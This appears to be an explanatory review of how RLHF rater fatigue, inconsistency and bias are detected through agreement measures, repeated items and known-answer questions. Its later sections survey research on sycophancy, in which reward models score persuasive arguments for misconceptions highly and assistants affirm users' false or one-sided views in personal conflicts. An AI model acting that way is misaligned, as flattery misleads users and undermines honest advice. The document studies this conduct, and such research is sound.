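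Suppose careful raters pick the correct answer to the savings question 70% of the time, while raters who skim pick it only 30% of the time because the other answer is longer and friendlier. The table shows the correct answer's share of the labels as raters take less care.

| Pairs judged with care | Correct answer's share if the rest are coin flips | Correct answer's share if the rest follow quick cues |
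|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 68% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 56% | 42% |

At the start of a shift, the two kinds of rater look almost the same. When care has fallen to 30%, the coin-flipper still picks the correct answer more often than not, while the skimmer more often picks the wrong one. The reward model could then learn to overvalue length, just as it can learn to overvalue agreeable wording.

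Position is a less harmful shortcut if software shuffles the answers. In one Bing test, 1,000 untrained judges saw two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. 32% preferred the green page when it was on the left, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Experienced judges in another test favoured the left by only about 2%. Shuffling doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because an answer is the same length in either position.

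It is still unclear whether tired raters rely more on quick cues when they compare assistant answers. The Bing judges' drift towards favourable scores fits the idea, but they graded one page at a time rather than comparing two. A developer with timestamped labels could test it by matching pairs for difficulty and checking whether the longer answer wins more often late in a session than early on.

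### An untested hypothesis about distressing work

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that distressing work could push many raters in the same direction. Someone who reads about abuse, self-harm or violence for weeks might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The material could come from the preference task itself or from content moderation for the same vendor. Nobody has tested the idea. Most of the evidence of strain comes from moderators, and there is no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels.

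If a fifth of labels came from raters in this state, and that state made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even vote would become 53% to 47% (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03). Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this three-point shift.

The hypothesis predicts that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing material. It also makes predictions about the models trained on their labels. The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to normal on factual ones. Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should offer distressed users much more validation than redirection towards coping strategies or outside help. On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, these models should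 tend to engage supportively rather than give a stock refusal.

Only the prediction about raters could link the pattern to their working conditions, and testing it would require records that companies keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a developer could deliberately produce the results described in the other four predictions by designing a warmer assistant. They say the hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for changes in topic, model and instructions.

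An incident at Bing makes a shared shift somewhat more plausible. In April 2021, a quality score that usually varied by about 0.1 points a day dropped by nearly 1.5 almost overnight. The drop came mostly from judges in a few countries where a major religious festival had just begun, and a fresh set of labels brought the score back to normal. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired or hungry judges caused the drop but can't prove it. Averaging tens of thousands of labels a day did not remove the error. However, distress differs from fasting or lost sleep, and the incident gives no reason to expect a preference for comforting answers.

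### A session plan that can detect drift

Many projects schedule breaks without testing whether they help. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of captioned images, raters worked in blocks of 45–50 minutes with compulsory breaks of 10–15 minutes, and did no more than about 40–50 images a day. The team set the daily limit after raters reported that their attention slipped beyond it. Such reports are a sensible starting point, but raters may not notice when their standards change.

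Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats to check the consistency of their ratings. Two of the researchers each judged 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers, marking whether each one annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, each saw the items in a different random order, and neither knew whether a paper dated from 2019 or 2026. In each batch, 40 items from early in a rater's order came back later under new identifiers, giving 80 repeats per rater.

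When relabeling items, one rater repeated the earlier label 76% of the time and the other 84%. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", but the first rater's standards still seem to have shifted. All of this rater's "annoying" labels for 2019 papers came in the second batch, and the rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 11.5% to 17.9% in a later set of items. The rater also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Bing's judges instead became more lenient with familiar material, adding about half a point each time they saw a page from the same website.

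Old and new papers were mixed in random order, so a stricter mood affected both, and the gap between them is more trustworthy than either rate alone. Zamaraeva and colleagues also repeated their analysis within each batch to see which results held. They judged single phrases, though, so their consistency rates shouldn't serve as a target for answer pairs. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not repeat their choice in about a third of cases, so labels often change even without a long shift.

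Repeating pairs at different points in a shift could separate tiredness from ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a rater judges 40 pairs early on Monday. On Thursday, she judges 20 of them again at the start of her shift and the other 20 at the end, assigned at random. If she changes more judgments at the end, tiredness is the likely cause. If she changes the same number at both times, changes in both directions suggest inconsistency, while a general move towards, say, shorter answers suggests a new standard. Swapping the positions of the two answers in half of the repeats would expose a rater who keeps picking the left side.

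The log should also record when each break starts and ends. Tired raters are likely to take more breaks, which can make breaks look harmful. A developer who wants to know whether breaks help should therefore set some break times at random. Thomas and colleagues recommend judging some items in more than one batch to reveal changes between batches. They also recommend considering a cap on labels per session or day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. This alert would go off constantly if raters were choosing between two shuffled answers, because a careful rater's runs average 2.

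Hidden repeats take up a lot of rater time when each comparison is long. At seven minutes a pair, 80 repeats take a rater more than nine hours. Repeating only short, easy pairs would take less time, but a tired rater is least likely to get those wrong.

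## Checking raters: agreement, known-answer questions and repeated items

A developer can check a rater's work by hiding repeated pairs among the items, comparing the rater's labels with those of other raters or an expert, or slipping in questions that have a clear answer. These checks measure different things, so a rater can do well on one and badly on another.

### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be high by chance alone. Suppose two raters label answers without reading them, each marking a random 90% as safe and the rest as unsafe. On average, both will choose "safe" for 81% of the answers and "unsafe" for 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time.

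Chance-corrected measures allow for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement that guessing would produce if each rater used the labels as often as she does now. If the two raters agreed on 85% of answers, kappa would be 0.03/0.18, or only 0.17. For a choice between two shuffled answers, guessing produces 50% agreement, so 75% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. A tie button lowers the chance level, which is why raw agreement with and without one isn't comparable.

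Careful raters can have a low kappa simply because their preferences differ. If, on every pair, 70% of careful raters prefer the same response, two of them will agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), for a kappa of 0.16. That is "slight" agreement by common rules of thumb. If both raters began choosing at random on a fifth of the pairs, their agreement would fall only to 55%.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are good, because raters who share a bias agree more. Suppose 60% of careful raters pick the correct answer on each pair, and the correct answer is the friendlier one half the time. Two careful raters agree on 52% of pairs. If each rater picked the friendlier answer on a random half of her pairs, regardless of its merits, agreement would rise to 63%. If each rater flipped a coin on those pairs instead, agreement would fall to 50.5%.

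Kappa would rise from 0.04 to 0.26 in the biased case. Its correction for chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks the left or right answer, which the bias doesn't change because shuffling makes the friendlier answer equally likely to be on either side. Removing raters who disagree with the rest could then make the data worse. A careful rater who joined the biased group would match her colleagues on 51% of pairs, while they matched one another on 63%, so she would be removed first.

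### Comparing a rater with an expert

In an expert audit, a manager or senior rater labels a sample of the rater's pairs, and the developer counts how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues worked out how much the developer can learn from this count about the effort share e, the fraction of pairs that the rater judges with care.

Suppose about 72% of careful raters prefer A on each pair, and so do 72% of experts. A careful rater and an expert will both pick A in about 52% of cases and both pick B in about 8%, so they agree 60% of the time. A coin flip agrees with the expert 50% of the time. A rater who takes care on 80% of the pairs therefore agrees on 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. The general formula is

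$$P(\text{agree with expert})=\frac{1+c\,e}{2}$$

where c measures how clear the pairs are to both sides. For a single pair it equals 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the share of careful raters who would choose A and q is the share of experts who would. Averaged over all the pairs, c is about 0.2 in this example. It would be 1 if careful raters and experts always chose the same answer.

To tell 60% from 58% with a 10% chance of misjudging either kind of rater, the developer needs the expert to label about 4,000 pairs for each rater. At seven minutes a pair, that takes more than 460 hours. Even an expert who always picked the majority's answer would raise c only to 0.44. That would cut the number to about 700 pairs, but careful raters with minority tastes would still disagree with her.

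c can be negative if the expert tends to prefer the response that the rater likes less. At c = −0.2, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 40% of the time and looks worse than one who guesses.

Counting agreements may not be the most efficient use of an expert, so Liu and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of pairs that any expert audit would need, even if the auditor knew the true share of people who prefer each answer. The minimum is 100 to 500 pairs per rater on three public datasets in which most choices are close, and far lower on a fourth, Skywork, because most of its preferences are clear. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company reviews her every week, an expert has to redo a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with the budget for that could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to check them.

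### Comparing a rater with herself

Repeated items avoid the problem of differing tastes, because the developer compares the rater's labels only with her own. In Liu and colleagues' model, a coin flip matches the earlier label half the time, while a careful rater changes her mind with probability δ/2. Her self-consistency is then

$$P(\text{same label})=\frac12+\frac{e(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With δ = 0.1, a rater who takes care on every pair repeats her label 95% of the time, and one who takes care on 80% of pairs repeats it 86% of the time. About 100 repeated pairs are enough to tell these raters apart. A pass mark of 92 out of 100 would fail about 6% of the fully careful raters and pass about 5% of those who take care on 80% of pairs. If the developer accepts 10% errors, as in the expert audit, 65 repeats are enough, while the expert audit needs 4,000 pairs.

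The comparison depends heavily on δ, and 0.1 may be optimistic. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their choices. If they were fully careful, δ would be about 0.67. At that value, self-consistency would be 67% with full care and 63% with 80% care, and a developer would need about 1,300 repeats to tell the two apart.

Repeated items also can't distinguish careless raters from careful ones whose opinions change. A rater who scores 86% could be guessing on a fifth of the pairs, but she could equally be answering every pair carefully and changing her mind on 14% of them. To interpret the score, the developer has to estimate how often careful raters change their minds (δ), using raters it has other reasons to trust.

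In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session, so that raters can't simply remember their first labels. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per rater and adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge an individual rater, but this seems too few. With 20 repeats, the standard error is about eight percentage points, nearly as wide as the gap between the two raters above.

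A biased rater can be perfectly consistent. One who always picks the longer answer will give the same label whenever a pair is repeated, so she will score higher on a repeated-item audit than careful raters who sometimes change their labels. Comparing her labels with an expert's is a better way to detect this bias, provided the expert doesn't favour long answers too. If length is unrelated to quality, she will agree with the expert only 50% of the time, and about 160 pairs are enough to distinguish her from a careful rater who agrees 60% of the time.

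### Known-answer questions

A known-answer question is a test item with a clear correct choice that the developer mixes in with the real work. In the expert formula, this raises c to 1. A fully careful rater gets every question right, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items gets 90% right. If the developer fails anyone who makes a single mistake, 22 questions are enough to catch nine out of ten such guessers. In practice, even careful raters sometimes make mistakes, so a fair pass mark has to be lower and the test a little longer.

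The three checks give very different results for the same raters. The table uses the values above (c = 0.2 and δ = 0.1) and assumes that the longer answer is better half the time, both on ordinary pairs and on known-answer questions.

| Rater | Agrees with the expert | Repeats her own label | Correct on known-answer questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful, with typical tastes | 60% | 95% | 100% |
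| Careful, with tastes opposed to the expert's | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Guesses every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The known-answer questions catch the last rater, who always picks the longer answer, only because the shorter answer is correct half the time. If the longer answer were always correct, she would get full marks. To check whether raters favor friendly or confident wording, a developer needs questions in which the correct answer is the blunter or more hesitant one.

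In a companion study, Liu and colleagues set two conditions for a good known-answer question. Its answer has to be clear, because nobody can tell a thoughtful choice from a random one on a pair that divides people evenly. It also has to look like the rest of the work, or raters will recognize it and be careful only on the test questions. They suggest using a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, since a small set is easier for raters to identify and share.

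A developer can use a reward model to find clear pairs cheaply. If the model estimates that a share P̂ of people would prefer the first answer, its certainty is 2|P̂ − ½|, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. The developer selects the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can then remove any doubtful ones. In most of the six datasets tested, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the 10% of pairs with the highest certainty. The preferences in one of the six datasets came from GPT-4.

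This method could carry a bias into the test. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers will make its most confident predictions on pairs where the better answer is also longer, and raters who favour long answers will pass easily. The final check by experts therefore matters more than the high accuracy suggests.

Liu and colleagues tested their two conditions on 90 people from Prolific. Each person saw nine questions, each with two responses, and had to choose the safer response. Two of the nine were known-answer questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these two were ordinary pairs in which the safer response was very clear. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence saying that the question was an attention check and which response to select. The safer response was also fairly clear in the remaining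 seven pairs, so accuracy on them could measure how carefully people worked.

| Type of known-answer question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction to select one response | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of question separated better raters from worse ones, and the ordinary-looking pairs separated them by about four points more. That difference is weak evidence, because each person answered only seven other questions and the standard error of the difference would be more than five points even if half of each group had passed.

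The instructed questions could also contradict the task, because the experimenters chose at random which response people had to select. In one published example, people were told to pick an answer that explains how to hurt a former partner on social media, when their task was to pick the safer answer. Someone who failed that question may have been following the main instructions.

Questions with clear answers are useful for testing raters, but they are also easy. Because every pair in the experiment had a clear answer, it provides little evidence about difficult comparisons.

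### When there is no preference to record

All these checks assume that raters have a preference but might fail to report it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters sometimes have no preference. They take the idea from survey research, in particular a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Converse asked people the same policy questions months apart and found that many people's later answers had almost no correlation with their earlier ones. He concluded that these people had no opinion and had answered anyway, and he called such answers non-attitudes.

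A rater may also construct her preference on the spot. She has a reason for her answer, but it depends on what the question happens to bring to mind, as in the preference reversals of Lichtenstein and Slovic. If asked again, she may think of something else. The distinction is useful to a developer because a rater without a preference needs a way to abstain, while one who constructs her preference may give steadier answers to a more specific question.

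The 1,500 raters in the PRISM dataset came from many countries, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They scored replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a hidden score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the dataset for cases in which one person had given the same reply, to the same prompt and from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average difference of 35 points.

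One person gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The person had written "Hello" and the model had replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another person scored a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, at 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues could not think of a preference that would explain such large changes and counted both cases as non-attitudes.

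The team counted a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference. The rater scored it 87 one time and 54 the other, and the reply could reasonably seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. In a few cases the rater seemed confused about the task, for example giving 91 to a response that only repeated the prompt. The table shows how the team classified all 44 cases.

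| Subject of the exchange | No preference | Constructed preference | Confusion about the task | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taste or personal judgment | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics or politics | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and similar tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The neat pattern is partly a result of the method. The team classified a case as having no preference when they could not imagine one, and they considered the subject when deciding, so greetings ended up in that category, as expected.

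Another, simpler explanation may be that the greeting's scores depended on the replies shown beside it. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM raters scored up to four models' replies together in the opening turn. A rater with steady tastes might well score the same greeting differently beside three dull replies than beside three charming ones. The classification doesn't account for the neighbouring replies.

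The 44 cases also do not show how common such swings are, because the team selected them for their large differences. The team's broader counts are hard to reconcile. In the main analysis, 19.9% of similar pairs in PRISM differed by at least 15 points, but the figure was 54.9% in a later check with the same similarity threshold. The later count covers nearly 44,000 pairs and may include different replies to the same prompt, which should get different scores. Neither figure is a sound estimate of how often a rater's preference is missing or unstable.

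### What ratings of harm can add

For their other tests, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). The same 100 people from Prolific rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system. The scale ran from 0 (for example, a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (for example, a question about child trafficking). Li and colleagues deliberately favoured borderline requests, on which people were likely to disagree.

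Some of that disagreement followed a pattern. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for the content of the requests. But a developer who treats all disagreement as error would discard these differences between groups, which are small but consistent rather than random.

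Nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests with similar meanings. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, an average of 16.7% of the rating gaps were above 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0.

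The two reactor requests probably weren't equivalent, since raters gave one version an average score of 80 and the other 65. If each person's scores had differed only because their mood changed, the averages should have been about equal, as they were for the other two pairs.

Another four pairs covered similar subjects but differed in severity. In 7.9% of cases, a rater scored the version that the team considered milder at least 15 points higher than the more severe one. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. These scores are harder to explain as a matter of taste, although a single researcher decided which version of each pair was worse.

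### Consistency and stricter judgments

Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent raters also judged requests more harshly. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping that person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to the person's ratings, and a lower ratio means that the person rates requests on the same theme similarly.

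Most people had ratios below 1. The half with the lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were pure noise, the two groups should have had about the same average. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

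The measure is a questionable guide to consistency, though. A request about how banks detect fraud and a request for help committing it share a theme but deserve different ratings. Someone who rates them differently will have a higher ratio than someone who rates everything about fraud as harmful, but may be the more careful judge. The link with harsher ratings might therefore reflect whether people judge by topic or by severity, rather than how reliable they are.

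Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated the effect of keeping only the consistent raters. They repeatedly drew panels of five and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. They report that filtering reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In their detailed results, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 (7.3%) changed when the panels contained only the less consistent ones. The reported 18.6% is probably the sum of the two, which comes to 18.7%.

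Even 11% would matter to a developer who builds a safety filter from these verdicts. But the dataset has many borderline requests, where a small shift in the average can change the verdict. Verdicts from panels of five also vary by chance. If 60% of all raters consider a request harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. We also can't tell from a change alone whether the original or the new verdict was right.

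These results concern ratings of single items, not choices between two answers. Suppose a rater scores answers A and B at 80 and 60 on Monday, and at 55 and 35 on Thursday. Both scores have dropped by 25 points, which would count as inconsistent, yet she prefers A on both days. If the two answers were only five points apart, a much smaller change in scores could reverse her preference. To learn how often choices change, a developer has to show raters the same pairs again. The PluriHarms ratings are even less like choices between answers, because people judged the requests and never saw an answer.

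### Could it all be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the possibility that these raters had preferences but weren't paying attention. The PluriHarms analysis excluded people who failed attention checks, and the rest handled the unambiguous requests sensibly. Carelessness, the researchers say, should have affected these easy items too.

Passing a few checks doesn't prove steady attention. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the items would still pass three two-option checks 73% of the time. Comparing the pairs is a better test of whether random lapses explain the large gaps between ratings. Ratings of the Goldman Sachs questions averaged about 6, so a random score on one question would usually be more than 30 points from the rating of the other. Ratings of the technical requests were nearer the middle of the scale, so a random score would be that far off only about two times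 in five. Random lapses should therefore have produced fewer large gaps on the technical pairs, but those pairs had four to five times as many.

This rules out lapses that are equally likely on every item, but not a rater who reads easy questions properly and skims difficult ones, reacting to a phrase such as "ignoring alarms" without working out what the request is for. In Xing's terms, the difficult items would have a low attention multiplier. For the greetings in PRISM, the two explanations may be impossible to separate, since a person who doesn't care how a chatbot says hello has little reason to pay attention.

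An experiment could separate carelessness from a lack of preference better than the existing data can. A developer could pay some raters to take longer over the repeated items. If they had been careless, their self-consistency should rise. If they had no preference, the extra time would make little difference, but many of them would use an "unsure" button. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering one, and suggest either leaving greetings out of preference data or asking only whether the reply to a greeting is acceptable.

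### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

A developer with consistency scores can drop the lowest-scoring raters or give their labels less weight in training. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest both, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that using their scores this way produces a better reward model. Liu and colleagues show how many checks a developer needs to estimate a rater's care, which doesn't settle that question either.

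Filtering out inconsistent raters helps if they are guessing, since their labels carry little information. It can do harm if they differ from the others in some other way. Suppose eight of ten raters read carefully and give the same label 95% of the time when an item is repeated, while the other two always pick the longer answer and so never change a label. Dropping the two least consistent raters removes two careful ones and raises the share of labels from the two who favor length from 20% to 25%. In PluriHarms, keeping the more consistent half would make the average verdict stricter, so a developer who did this to reduce noise would also change the standard of harm.

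A fair trial would train one reward model on labels from the consistent raters and another on the same number of labels drawn from everyone, so that a smaller dataset doesn't hide the effect. The test pairs, like the savings question with its forgotten fee, would need correct answers that don't depend on either group's judgment. If the consistent raters also labeled the test pairs, the model trained on their choices would probably score higher whether or not their choices were better.

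## Testing whether raters favoured agreeable answers

Agreeing with a user is often right. If the user in the savings example had written that money growing at 6% a year doubles in about 12 years, raters should prefer an answer that confirms it. The user wrote 17 years, which is wrong, so an answer that confirms it is sycophantic. A preference for the confirming answer gets the same label in both cases, so to find out whether raters favoured sycophancy, a developer first has to know whether the user's claim was true.

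Many claims are not plainly true or false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into seven kinds: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported by evidence, contested, based on religion or values, and unverifiable. "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable, and an assistant can sympathise without knowing whether it happened. The paper counts answers that challenge a user who is right as failures, as well as answers that agree with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief, and proves that training can amplify a bias towards agreement in the labels.

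### The evidence from 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice:

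$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi_i$$

P is the chance that the rater prefers the first answer. φ_i is 1 if the first answer has more of feature i, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if they are equal. α_i is the weight of feature i.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature had a large effect. The strongest raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% when all other features were equal. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to win.

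This result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it sounds. GPT-4 judged which answer "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user, and agreeing with a preference can make an answer better. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, for example, a recipe without meat is the better answer. Nobody checked whether the users' beliefs were true, either. The truthfulness feature adjusts for some of this, but only as well as GPT-4 could judge truth in 2023.

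In their other experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 claims they considered misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three kinds of reply. The first simply denied the claim, for example "I don't think that's right." The second corrected the user and explained why. The third, sycophantic reply argued persuasively for the misconception and was the best of 4,096 attempts by a language model.

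The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare denial for 95% of the misconceptions. The denial was a single sentence with no explanation, so this result may reflect the value of an explanation more than a preference for falsehood. The reward model usually scored the explained corrections higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

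Crowdworkers compared the explained correction with the sycophantic reply. Five of them judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 choices. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They never judged the bare denials, so the 95% figure doesn't describe human choices.

The crowdworkers could not look anything up and were asked only which reply was better. They also weren't the users who held the beliefs, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make them more reliable. The experiment therefore shows that a persuasive argument for a falsehood can convince some people who cannot check it, but not that anyone liked being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably one of several causes of sycophancy, since Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

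### Sorting real choices by whether the user was right

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reanalysed existing preference data using a method to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept only those in which the user made a claim, leaving 41,783 graded instances. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests. In Arena, visitors voted on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, people in five countries chose among four answers.

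An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged the validity of each claim and then scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower.

| Result | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
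| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and just over 52% in Community Alignment. Language doesn't explain the difference, because the English part of Community Alignment had a margin of only +0.7.

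These totals still mix users who were right with users who were wrong. The next table breaks down some of the totals, with margins in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
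| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When users were right, raters in all three datasets favoured the more agreeable answer, as they should. When users made invalid moral claims, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, more than for any other kind of claim in the table, but raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

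When a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the margin for agreement among Arena's voters was −3.5 points, so they favoured the less agreeable answer. They favoured agreement more when the user seemed unwilling to hear criticism. This was true even for valid claims, where the margin was +21.8 points, compared with +13.4 for open users. The stakes had no consistent effect. As they rose from low to high, Arena's margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while HH-RLHF's shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

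Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted outright failures, in which an answer agreed with the user when it should have challenged them. The preferred answer alone failed in 10.9% of Arena pairs, and the rejected answer alone in 8.8%. The gap was 2.0 points before rounding, compared with 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters disliked the opposite failure slightly more than they favoured this one. The preferred answer alone wrongly challenged the user in 2.2% of Arena pairs, and the rejected answer alone in 6.3%.

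In the new figures, much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and the rest depends on the subject, the user's attitude and the dataset. This supports a narrower claim than the common explanation of sycophancy, that raters generally like agreement and so teach assistants to flatter. Training on these labels could still produce sycophancy, because if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels to test this, though they did test AI-written grading criteria as another source of sycophancy.

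Community Alignment's average margin was small, but it also varied by type of claim. Among American raters, the margin was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 points for contested claims that users made about themselves. The +10.1 figure comes from 375 pairs, so its standard error is at least 3.6 points.

### How far to trust the AI grader

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their grading method with the judgments of three of the researchers on 299 answers. It matched the human majority on 92% of them. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority considered inappropriately agreeable, but also 24 that the majority considered acceptable. The method therefore overstates how common inappropriate agreement is, though this matters less when both answers in a pair are graded by the same standard.

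On the preference data itself, any two of the three AI graders the team tried agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or on a tie, in only 54–61% of pairs. All three still found positive margins in every dataset, from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would shrink a margin towards zero, so raters' real preference for agreeable answers could be larger than these margins.

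The split by validity is less secure than the totals. The grader assessed both whether the user was right and how far each answer agreed. If it labelled a false claim as true, it would have put the pair in the valid group and counted a sycophantic winner as warranted agreement, making raters look better than they were. The grader could also have made raters look worse, because it labelled each conversation by its worst claim and the average Arena conversation contained 2.5 claims. An answer in the invalid group could therefore score as agreeable partly because it rightly endorsed another of the user's claims. The checks with other graders covered the totals but not these groups, so a developer should confirm the gap between +23.4 and −2.3 with human judgments of validity before relying on it.

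### Users' ratings of agreeable assistants

People who bring their own problems to an assistant also tend to rate agreement highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on how users respond.

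In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People whose assistant took their side rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less inclined to repair the relationship.

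This comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of sycophancy, because the alternative was an assistant instructed to condemn the user. Participants might have rated balanced advice higher. Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts either, so some of the agreement may have been warranted. The question of fault was partly addressed in the other experiment, where 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post whose author other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They again rated the reply that took the writer's side 9% higher. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, though, and ratings of single answers don't always match choices between two.

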